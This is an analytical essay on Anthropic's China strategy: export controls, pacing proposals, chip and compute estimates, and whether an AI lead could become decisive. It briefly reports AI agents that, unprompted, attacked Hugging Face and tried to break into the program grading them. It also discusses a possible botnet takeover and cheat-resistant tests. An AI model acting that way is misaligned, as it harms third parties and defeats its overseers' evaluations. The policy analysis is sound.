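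In the paper, Anthropic also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts and says that their prospects are best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". It gives no example, and the history of nuclear arms control is mixed. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in 1963, when the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviets had largely caught up. A government that is far behind may suspect that a safety agreement would keep it there.

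### The lead as a buffer

At the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that a lead would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully. Export controls would give them "a buffer that they can 'spend'" on this care, though they would still have to go fast enough to win comfortably. He says in a footnote that the buffer can't last more than a few years, because after that the autocracies will make their own chips. He thinks this approach could achieve "a slight moderation", but he calls stopping AI or even slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable". If one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on.

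The buffer argument comes down to simple arithmetic:

lead left over = present lead + extra delay imposed on China − delay the democracies accept

Suppose the democracies are 9 months ahead and slow down by 12. The controls must then set China back by more than 3 extra months to keep the democracies in front, and by 15 to leave them with the 12-month lead that Anthropic gives as its lower figure. If the democracies slow down by two years, they need China set back by 27 months to finish with the same lead, which is close to the most that Amodei thinks controls can do.

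The sum leaves out an effect that helps Amodei. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up partly by training their own models on the answers of American ones. If so, slower progress in America would give them less to copy, and China would slow down somewhat without any new controls, though nobody knows by how much.

### The pacing proposal of September 2026

Eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei asked for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during the summer a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over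 much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when other people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. Slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and researchers used that time on alignment, it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would also use the time to fix weak monitoring and test environments, learn to read what happens inside models, and design tests that models can't cheat.

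The plan has three steps, and they needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
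3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, Amodei divides the third step into four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he models on the American and Soviet talks that limited missiles. The column points out that satellites could count missiles, but a datacenter where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei knows that secret cheating is a problem, but the comparison with missiles makes it look easier to solve than it is.

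The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft and copying of models. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. By the arithmetic above, America can do both if China slows down by more. But if China won't agree to slow down, export controls have to cause nearly all of its slowdown, and they give it a reason not to agree.

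The column draws on a mathematical model of a two-sided race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting the laggard's supply of chips doesn't end it. A model with two players and four variables can't settle what China would do, but the results suggest it is worth telling Beijing more about what has gone wrong in American laboratories, which would take little effort. According to the column, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such information.

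In his latest statement, Part 2 of the essay (30 November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and still wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the hotline for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. His main new proposal is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a newly trained model may be used to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on its own most advanced new models, except for safety work. A 90-day wait alone would have to delay four successive generations of models to gain one year.

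### How much time safety needs

A year or two may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so he thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, then try very hard for a deal, and resume only if the talks failed. He reads Amodei as expecting a slowdown within America to be nearly enough, but grants that Amodei never says so outright.

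The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the same assumption. Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe, because otherwise Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier would be hard to justify. Amodei does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Much of the disagreement about pacing comes from this estimate of how much extra time alignment needs. If it needs an extra year, a lead over China could provide most of that time, and the buffer argument is good. If it needs ten, no proposed lead would be long enough, and only an agreement that included China would help. Amodei gives no detailed reason for choosing a year or two. According to Freedom Bunker, he also puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the democracies' lead today is too short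 for even his own estimate unless they set China back.

### Whether the jobs are compatible

Safety and buying time are fairly compatible aims. A country that is comfortably ahead has time to test its models, and slowing down is one way to use its lead. Both aims are also partly compatible with the 2024 offer, since a coalition that is a year or two ahead has something to trade while it works on safety.

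The aims of gaining time and creating a lasting unipolar world conflict, because a coalition that uses up its lead to gain time can't also keep it. In January 2025 Amodei thought the lead might become durable because AI would help to build smarter AI. In November 2026 he wanted a legal speed limit on that process. A coalition with far more chips than anyone else could still pull ahead under the limit, though more slowly, and an American law wouldn't bind China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, allies and everything else that makes a country strong. If a country can't control its own AI, a bigger lead only brings it to the danger sooner.

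Bargaining and containment also conflict, though less sharply. To bargain with a government, the coalition has to accept that the government will remain in power to keep its side of the deal. Containment as Amodei describes it includes weakening autocracies from within, and the view that autocracy is unacceptable goes further. A state can do some of both. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while trying to contain it, but by then it had largely given up trying to bring down the Soviet government, and Soviet leaders could see that.

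### Continuity and change since 2024

In most respects, the 2026 texts continue the 2024 strategy. Amodei has kept the coalition, the stick and the carrot. The June essay describes all three in more detail. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has said that a democratic lead matters less now.

There is some evidence that the aims have narrowed. The "eternal 1991" seems to have disappeared. Anthropic now expects a contest without a finish line, Amodei's footnote on DeepSeek limits the goal to preventing military dominance, and the June essay leaves some room for states that aren't democracies. But the January essay's plans for limiting repression inside autocracies are more ambitious than anything in the three paragraphs of 2024, where Amodei hoped to help dissidents mainly by getting information to them. His aims have varied from text to text, and I don't see them becoming steadily more modest.

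Amodei's advice on speed has changed much more clearly. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly. In January 2026 he thought it could moderate its pace slightly, and he described himself as "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI, with bioweapons as a possible exception. By September he wanted companies to slow down and governments to look for agreements with China that might go as far as a full pause. He attributes the change to events over the summer. It is a real revision, because his strategy depends on being ahead and he now wants those in the lead to hold back.

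Amodei's reason for staying ahead has not changed. In November he again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The word "first" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that the competition has no finish line. If there is no finish line, democracies could recover from building it a few months after China, and a longer slowdown would be less dangerous than Amodei suggests. But if building it first is decisive, democracies have much less time for a slowdown.

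## Whether democracies can gain and keep a lead

Amodei's strategy depends on democracies being able to gain a lead in AI. Since 2024, he and Anthropic have based the case that they can on chips, citing numbers that outsiders can partly check. Those numbers hold up fairly well, but the claim that an advantage in chips could become a one-to-two-year lead in AI itself is much weaker.

### The chip argument

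In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods sooner, and so get more out of every chip. The best chips come from the United States and its allies, and China can't make enough of its own. If these countries refuse to sell to China, Chinese companies should fall behind.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this case to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He thinks China is ahead in much else. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's.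 McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which would mean the American lead rests on chips alone.

Chhabra considers chipmaking machines a more durable source of leverage than chips, which can be smuggled and stockpiled. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, can't legally sell them to China. Without them, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has struggled to get beyond a process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

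The democracies' chip supply is also vulnerable. When asked at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 what might stop AI progress, Amodei put an interruption in the supply of chips first. His example was a military conflict over Taiwan, which he described only as a "small, disputed territory".

Amodei thinks export controls are worth having even if they are imperfect, because he expects powerful AI soon. In their January 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal, he and Pottinger called for "proactive development efforts and strong export controls" and said they expected that by 2027 AI could do work that takes people months or years, such as designing new weapons. If that forecast is right, the controls only have to work for the few years in which powerful AI arrives.

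### Where Anthropic's figures come from

Anthropic's paper says Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Both numbers come from a scenario that McGuire deliberately made generous to Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. He multiplied the performance of each company's chips, taken from its published plans, by the number he expected it to make. In his middle scenario, the figures are below 3 percent for 2026 and 1 percent for 2027. Anthropic doesn't mention that it used the generous scenario, an omission that makes its own case look weaker.

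The generous scenario has turned out to be closer to reality than McGuire expected. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, now estimates that Huawei made that many. For 2026, Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two scenarios, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's would still provide less than 4 percent as much computing power in total, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's range of uncertainty.

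Epoch notes that these comparisons ignore memory and software, among other things, and that Huawei's software is less mature, so its real share is probably lower. The comparisons also cover only two companies, so they don't measure the gap between the two countries. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, and Chinese companies use many chips that Huawei didn't make.

Anthropic's next figure does compare countries. The company says America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, and cites "one study" without giving its assumptions. Estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, show how much such ratios depend on policy. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times if China neither bought nor smuggled any. If China could buy unlimited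 numbers of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2024, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Eleven is a plausible figure for controls that work well but still let some chips through.

The possible lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own estimate. The paper contains no calculation converting 11 times the compute into a lead in months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Anthropic puts American models "at least several months" ahead but admits that such estimates are uncertain. Kyle Chan put the gap at "several months or more" in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. Amodei said in November that the lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

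Epoch has also measured the gap, using an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. It tracks how long Chinese models take to match each American score. In January 2026, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were only about three months behind the best models of any kind.

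The figure for open models is a poor measure of China's progress because some open models are American, and Anthropic says Chinese companies have started to keep their best models to themselves. Both figures also leave out unreleased models, and a developer can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Tests of hacking skill would be more relevant to military power than most of the tests in such an index, but they too would measure only what one copy of a model can do. A country with 11 times the compute can run many more copies, so its advantage could be larger than you would expect from the gap in months.

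### From chips to months

A rough calculation shows what lead to expect from chips alone. McGuire reports that the compute used to train the best models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. Add Amodei's fourfold yearly saving from better methods, and the frontier advances as if compute grew about 17-fold a year. A country with the same methods but a seventeenth of the compute would therefore be one year behind:

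lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(17)

| Policy on chips | American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling (IFP) | 21 to 49 times | 13 to 16 months |
| Tighter controls (Anthropic) | 11 times | 10 months |
| Unlimited H200 sales (IFP) | 1.2 to 6.7 times | 1 to 8 months |

By this calculation, Anthropic's 11-fold advantage gives a lead of slightly less than 12 months, the bottom of its 12-to-24-month range. A 24-month lead would require a nearly 300-fold advantage. The formula assumes that both countries use the same share of their compute for training and that the ratio of their compute stays constant. It also assumes that Chinese companies learn new methods as soon as American ones do. If they learn them later, the lead is longer, and Anthropic expects AI that does research to strengthen this effect.

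So far, however, Chinese companies have done better than their chips would predict. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as America in 2026, which by the formula should leave it more than a year behind. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies get American chips in other ways and copy American models through distillation. If so, closing those routes would widen the gap. The other explanation is that good researchers can make up for scarce chips better than Anthropic believes, in which case tighter controls would gain less time than it hopes. Both are probably partly true, and we can't tell from the size of the gap alone which matters more.

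*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough compute in one place, rather than how national totals compare. A country with a tenth of America's chips could match one American company if it gave most of them to a single developer.

### How chips get through

The largest known leak came from a manufacturer's failure, not smuggling. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, made about three million chip dies (the bare silicon at the heart of a chip) for a Chinese company secretly acting for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these gave China as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100s. Most of the chips Huawei has sold so far may therefore depend on foreign parts.

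Smuggling is harder to measure. According to City Journal, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smuggled chips provided about 10 percent of China's training capacity in 2024, though the share could have been as high as 40 percent. In one case, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

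Chinese companies can also rent chips legally, because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian datacenters on chips they couldn't buy at home. King thinks Chinese companies probably rent the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s, though nobody keeps a public count. That would equal about three quarters of Huawei's chip production in 2026. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

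The controls have thus held back China's chip production more than its access to chips. This supports Anthropic's call for better enforcement. It also means the present gap is weak evidence of how well a strictly enforced ban would work.

### The case against the controls

Critics argue that export controls push China to build the industry the controls are meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how the 2022 ban destroyed Chinese researchers' trust in American supplies and made it rational for them to look first for alternatives to Nvidia. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* advises taking such predictions seriously.

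Amodei conceded to the Council on Foreign Relations that the controls might stimulate China's chip industry, and that China would eventually catch up in hardware, perhaps in ten or twenty years, but he cares more about the years before then. Anthropic adds that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips well before the controls began. Epoch's forecast mostly supports Amodei and Anthropic for this decade. China is quickly learning to make high-bandwidth memory, the specialised memory whose shortage limits Huawei's output, but Epoch still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

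The controls therefore look best if powerful AI comes soon. If it takes until the late 2030s, they may have slowed China early on, when the delay mattered little, and led it to build its own chip supply by the time powerful AI arrives.

Critics also point to efficiency. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a strong model with 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, at a cost of about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that companies no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in 2025 that they were wrong. He points out that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments that came before it.

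Amodei replies that efficiency makes export controls more important, because a billion dollars' worth of chips can now produce a much better model than before. This is a good answer about relative position, since American companies can use the same efficient methods, but it doesn't address dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. If costs fall fourfold a year, a country with an eleventh of the compute will be able to train today's best American model about 21 months from now without buying another chip.

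Others want to sell China chips to keep it dependent. They argue that a Chinese industry that runs on Nvidia's chips and software would have less reason to build its own, and that American companies would earn the profits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Nvidia's supporters also point to China's growing chip capacity, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that most of this capacity is for simple chips used in cars and washing machines.

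Chhabra told the Senate that the only "addiction" Beijing will accept is other countries' addiction to China. He expects Beijing to buy American chips only until it can replace them, as he thinks it did with telecoms equipment. IFP also doubts that selling American chips to China would slow its chipmakers, because they can't meet demand at home and Beijing can require companies to buy from them. American chips would then add to China's supply and replace very little of it.

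Amodei replies more harshly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison is a good answer to people who count market share as a victory whatever the customer does with the product. But AI chips, unlike nuclear weapons, have thousands of uses, most of them peaceful. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the army, but Anthropic says the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A civilian company can make something an army wants, which weakens the Cairo Review's point, though it doesn't make chips equivalent to nuclear weapons.

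The Cairo Review also says the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and led China to restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that Western factories need. Anthropic's paper doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits. They matter for a coalition because some fall on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies, whose governments have to agree to the rules.

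### American policy up to mid-2026

The US government has not followed Amodei's advice consistently. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, as he had asked, but later in the year it agreed to allow some sales. It then refused to let Nvidia sell a version of its newer Blackwell chips. Chhabra praised that refusal in his testimony and urged the government not to approve the H200 either. Six days later, the Trump administration announced that it would approve the H200.

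Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider each application to export chips to China separately. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains that exports of a chip can't exceed half the number shipped to American users, and that sellers must certify that American customers won't go short. IFP estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in a year. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the limit at 890,000 chips and calculates that sales on that scale would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent.

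Chinese customers had reportedly ordered over two million H200s by January, and Nvidia made about 250,000 before it paused production in March to wait for Beijing's approval. Washington cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, but Brookings reports that no chips had been sold by mid-May because Beijing kept objecting.

Beijing's reluctance to buy was awkward for both sides of the argument. Those who hope to make China dependent on American chips need China to want to buy them. On the other side, McGuire had called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but when Washington offered better chips, Beijing held back again. It may have been waiting for Blackwells, or it may have decided that protecting Huawei was worth a few years of scarcity. In either case, China itself was responsible for much of the restriction on its chip supply in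 the spring of 2026, and Beijing could lift that part at any time.

### If the gap is four months

Anthropic illustrates the danger of inaction with a scenario in which Chinese models are "only a few months behind" in 2028. Many estimates already put them about that far behind. Democracies therefore have to lengthen their lead, not just defend it, to reach Anthropic's good scenario.

Suppose the gap was four months in mid-2026. For it to reach 12 months by mid-2028, Chinese companies would have to make no more than 16 months' worth of American progress in those two years, about two thirds of the American pace. Well-enforced controls might achieve that. For the gap to reach 24 months, they would have to make no more than four months' worth, a sixth of the American pace, even though China would keep its researchers, its power stations and the chips it already has. Companies typically go on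 using chips to train frontier models for about four years.

A four-month lead also leaves little time to slow down for safety. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three quarters of the lead if China didn't wait too. To slow down by a year and still finish a year ahead, democracies would need to set China back by another 20 months.

Democracies could still be ahead in other ways, since they would have far more chips to run their models on. They would probably stay ahead for some years, because nobody expects China to match American chip production this decade. The available evidence supports a lead of some months, perhaps growing to a year if governments close the loopholes. A two-year lead is possible only if nearly everything goes right, including Beijing's choices about what to buy.

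## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Tighter export controls might give democracies a one-year lead over China in AI, but it isn't obvious how much power that would bring. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that an autocracy with a large enough lead could go on to rule the world. If he is right, a democratic coalition with the same lead might also gain the lasting advantage he hoped for in 2024. If leads in AI don't work that way, the coalition's position would be more like America's in 1945, which was enviable but didn't last.

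### Degrees of advantage

The strongest kind of lead is Nick Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. KatjaGrace (2014) summarises his chapter on it in *Superintelligence 7* and separates whether an AI project would get such an advantage from whether the project would use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to use the advantage this way.

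EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every present and future attack. Russia, for example, couldn't stop America from arming Ukraine, even though it could destroy most American cities in an afternoon.

The other kinds of lead are weaker or are defined less by force. A clear advantage requires only noticeably better AI, and military superiority requires only a good chance of winning a war. The United States has had military superiority over North Korea for decades without persuading it to give up nuclear weapons.

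A runaway advantage is a lead that grows by itself because each generation of AI helps build the next. The term describes how a lead changes, so a runaway advantage can be small today.

### From a lead to dominance

The argument that a lead in AI could become decisive has four steps:

1. The leader uses its AI to do AI research, so its next models arrive sooner.
2. Rivals have weaker AI to help with their own research, so the gap grows.
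3. The leader turns its better AI into weapons, cyberattacks and industrial output.
4. Rivals find no answer before the leader has won.

Whether the gap grows depends partly on how fast AI improves once it does the research. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a project that started a month late could still be far behind when the leader finished. If the same improvement took ten years, a month's delay would hardly matter.

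Ideas also leak between projects. KatjaGrace notes that until a project's AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be advancing at a similar rate. Chinese companies benefit from this kind of leak when they train their models on the outputs of American ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed a dissenting view to the same summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread worldwide, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. In his view, a small group that keeps an invention to itself will do further research more slowly than everyone else and be overtaken, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he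 thought conceivable but unlikely.

This is a good argument against a start-up taking over the world, but it is weaker against the entente. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so tripling its productivity would let it match everyone else combined if nobody else's productivity rose. That condition is hard to meet, because American companies sell access to their models abroad. Very capable AI doesn't give anyone a strategic advantage if its many copies work for different owners with different aims.

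Turning better AI into military power takes more than intelligence. Amodei worries about swarms of "millions or billions" of armed drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a government on strategy. A cyberattack needs little besides computers, so a better model could make a difference within weeks. Drones need motors, batteries and explosives, so China's lead in manufacturing would help it build them even if its AI were worse.

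Armed forces also have to learn to use the AI they get. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, and many of those interviewed thought adoption would be the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast and said that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." A country that is six months behind in AI but two years ahead in adopting it could have the stronger military.

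On whether rivals could respond, Amodei compares a country without powerful AI facing a country with it to mice at war with humans. The comparison fits a rival that has nothing similar, but a rival a year behind would have last year's models, perhaps in millions of copies, and would put up a much better fight. Amodei argues that countermeasures such as drone defences will work only for a country whose own AI is "comparably" smart and numerous. Whether a lead would be decisive depends on how close the rival's AI has to be, which he doesn't specify.

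### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and "substantially accelerating" its work on new models. Some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had done better than any human candidate on one of the company's engineering interviews. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

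Several newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5. By September Amodei thought the loop had sped up sharply, though it still needed people at the end of the year.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which is well placed to know how its engineers work but also sells coding tools. Amodei cites one outside measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50 percent reliability. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the model speeds up a company's research.

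Coding is only part of AI research, so automating it can speed up research only so much. Amodei says that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, managing computers and deciding what to build. Suppose writing code takes up half of a research team's time and AI starts doing it instantly. The team then works twice as fast, and any further speedup has to come from AI taking over the other half of the work.

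Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments, which need chips. If compute matters as much as Anthropic says, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for the same chips, at least until they found experiments that needed less compute. This limits the feedback loop but helps the side with more chips, since a coalition with 11 times China's compute could test far more of its AI researchers' ideas. AI is probably speeding up AI research, but the evidence falls well short of showing a loop that runs without people and leaves rivals ever further behind.

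### Amodei's two positions

In footnote 10 of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei played down the effect of using AI to build more powerful AI because he expected diminishing returns to intelligence. By January 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage" that might make the leader difficult to catch, and he wanted to make sure no authoritarian country reached this feedback loop first.

The footnote was about science outside AI, while the warning is about which country will be ahead. A company could get far ahead of its competitors in AI while cancer research was still limited by how fast cells grow. Cyberattacks and some other military uses also avoid the limits Amodei described in 2024, such as the need for clinical trials.

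But diminishing returns to intelligence make a lead less valuable as well as slowing science. If each increase in intelligence adds less power than the one before, a follower with somewhat weaker AI loses less by being behind. In an interview quoted in a comment under the LessWrong forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some things than 100 million AI geniuses. If the same is true of war, a country with 100 million AI geniuses has less to fear from a rival with a Machine God.

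LessWrong readers disagree about how to interpret Amodei's view of AI progress. One, in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, complains that he gives no reason why AI should stop improving at around the level of the best humans. Another, in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks he expects AI to improve itself but to hit steep diminishing returns early.

The second reading reconciles the footnote with the warning fairly well. The leader would pull away quickly at first, and then its extra intelligence would matter less and less. The dangerous period would be the months when one side had powerful AI and the other didn't. Once both had it, the leader's AI could keep getting further ahead without adding much to its advantage in power. But this reading also undermines Amodei's hope that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, unless war has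 fewer bottlenecks than medicine.

### What a lead is worth

METR's measure, the length of task that an AI can do, gives a rough idea of what a lead in months means. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace. The leader's AI can then handle tasks longer than its rival's by this factor:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lead in months ÷ 4)

| Lead | Ratio of task lengths | What the leader's AI can do when its rival's can do 8-hour tasks |
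|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 16 hours, or two working days |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 hours, or eight working days |
| 24 months | 64 | 512 hours, or about three months of work |

The 64-fold ratio in the last row compares what one copy of each model can do, not the military strength of the two countries. Military strength also depends on how many copies a country can run and on its stocks of ships, missiles and trained soldiers, none of which doubles every four months. METR's figures are also for tasks that a model fails half the time. That failure rate may be acceptable in writing software, where someone can check the result and try again, but a general planning a surprise attack would want a more reliable model.

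A huge quantity of AI output doesn't automatically make a country powerful. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips, which could produce several times the text of all the books ever written in a single day. They add that AI at this scale has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because it isn't capable enough or because nobody has found the right way to use it.

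The ratio can also understate a lead. If finding a new way to track submarines took three months of continuous work, the leader's AI would find it, but an AI that could manage only eight hours might never do so. If capability rises smoothly, however, the follower reaches the same point two years later, so the leader would have to find the method, build the equipment and win with it within those two years.

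The table assumes that AI improves at a steady rate, in which case a four-month lead is always worth a factor of two. A runaway advantage requires progress to speed up. Suppose the first doubling of task length takes four months, each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, and the rival stays exactly four months behind. After four months, the leader's AI can do tasks twice as long as the rival's AI can. That ratio grows to 3.5 after a year and almost nine after 16 months, even though the rival is still only four months behind.

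By the same arithmetic, the leader would go through infinitely many doublings in 20 months. Something has to slow it down before then, such as a shortage of chips or the physical limits described in the 2024 essay. How far ahead the leader ends up depends on when that slowdown comes, which nobody knows.

### The nuclear deterrent

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them against an invader, however good the invader's AI is. Amodei isn't sure this threat would deter an invader with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He suggests that powerful AI might find ways to locate and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. A conqueror might also use surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment to retaliate. Or it could send a drone swarm and bet that its victim wouldn't start a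 nuclear war over it. Amodei admits that these things may be impossible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

Submarines matter most because they are the hardest part of a nuclear force for an enemy to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that a decade of work produces a century of progress. By 2040, the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's life.

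The example shows how badly military planning could fail if science speeds up, but not that the submarines would be found. A navy would still have to build the new sensors, spread them across the oceans and keep them working while its enemy tried to destroy them. Seawater would still block most radio waves and light, however intelligent the AI. The submarines' owners could also use AI to make them quieter or to fill the sea with decoys. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a decisive advantage is possible.

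An attacker would also need to find nearly every submarine at once. Suppose an enemy has five at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has only a 77 percent chance of destroying all five, and a single survivor could still wreck several cities. The attacker would also have to deal with land-based missiles and bombers.

But the attempts might not be independent. A discovery that exposes one submarine could expose them all, and a successful attack on the command system could stop every submarine from firing. This makes command systems the more worrying target, though governments have prepared for losing contact with their submarines. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An attack on warning satellites could also backfire, since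 a country that suddenly loses them may conclude that missiles are on the way and fire its own.

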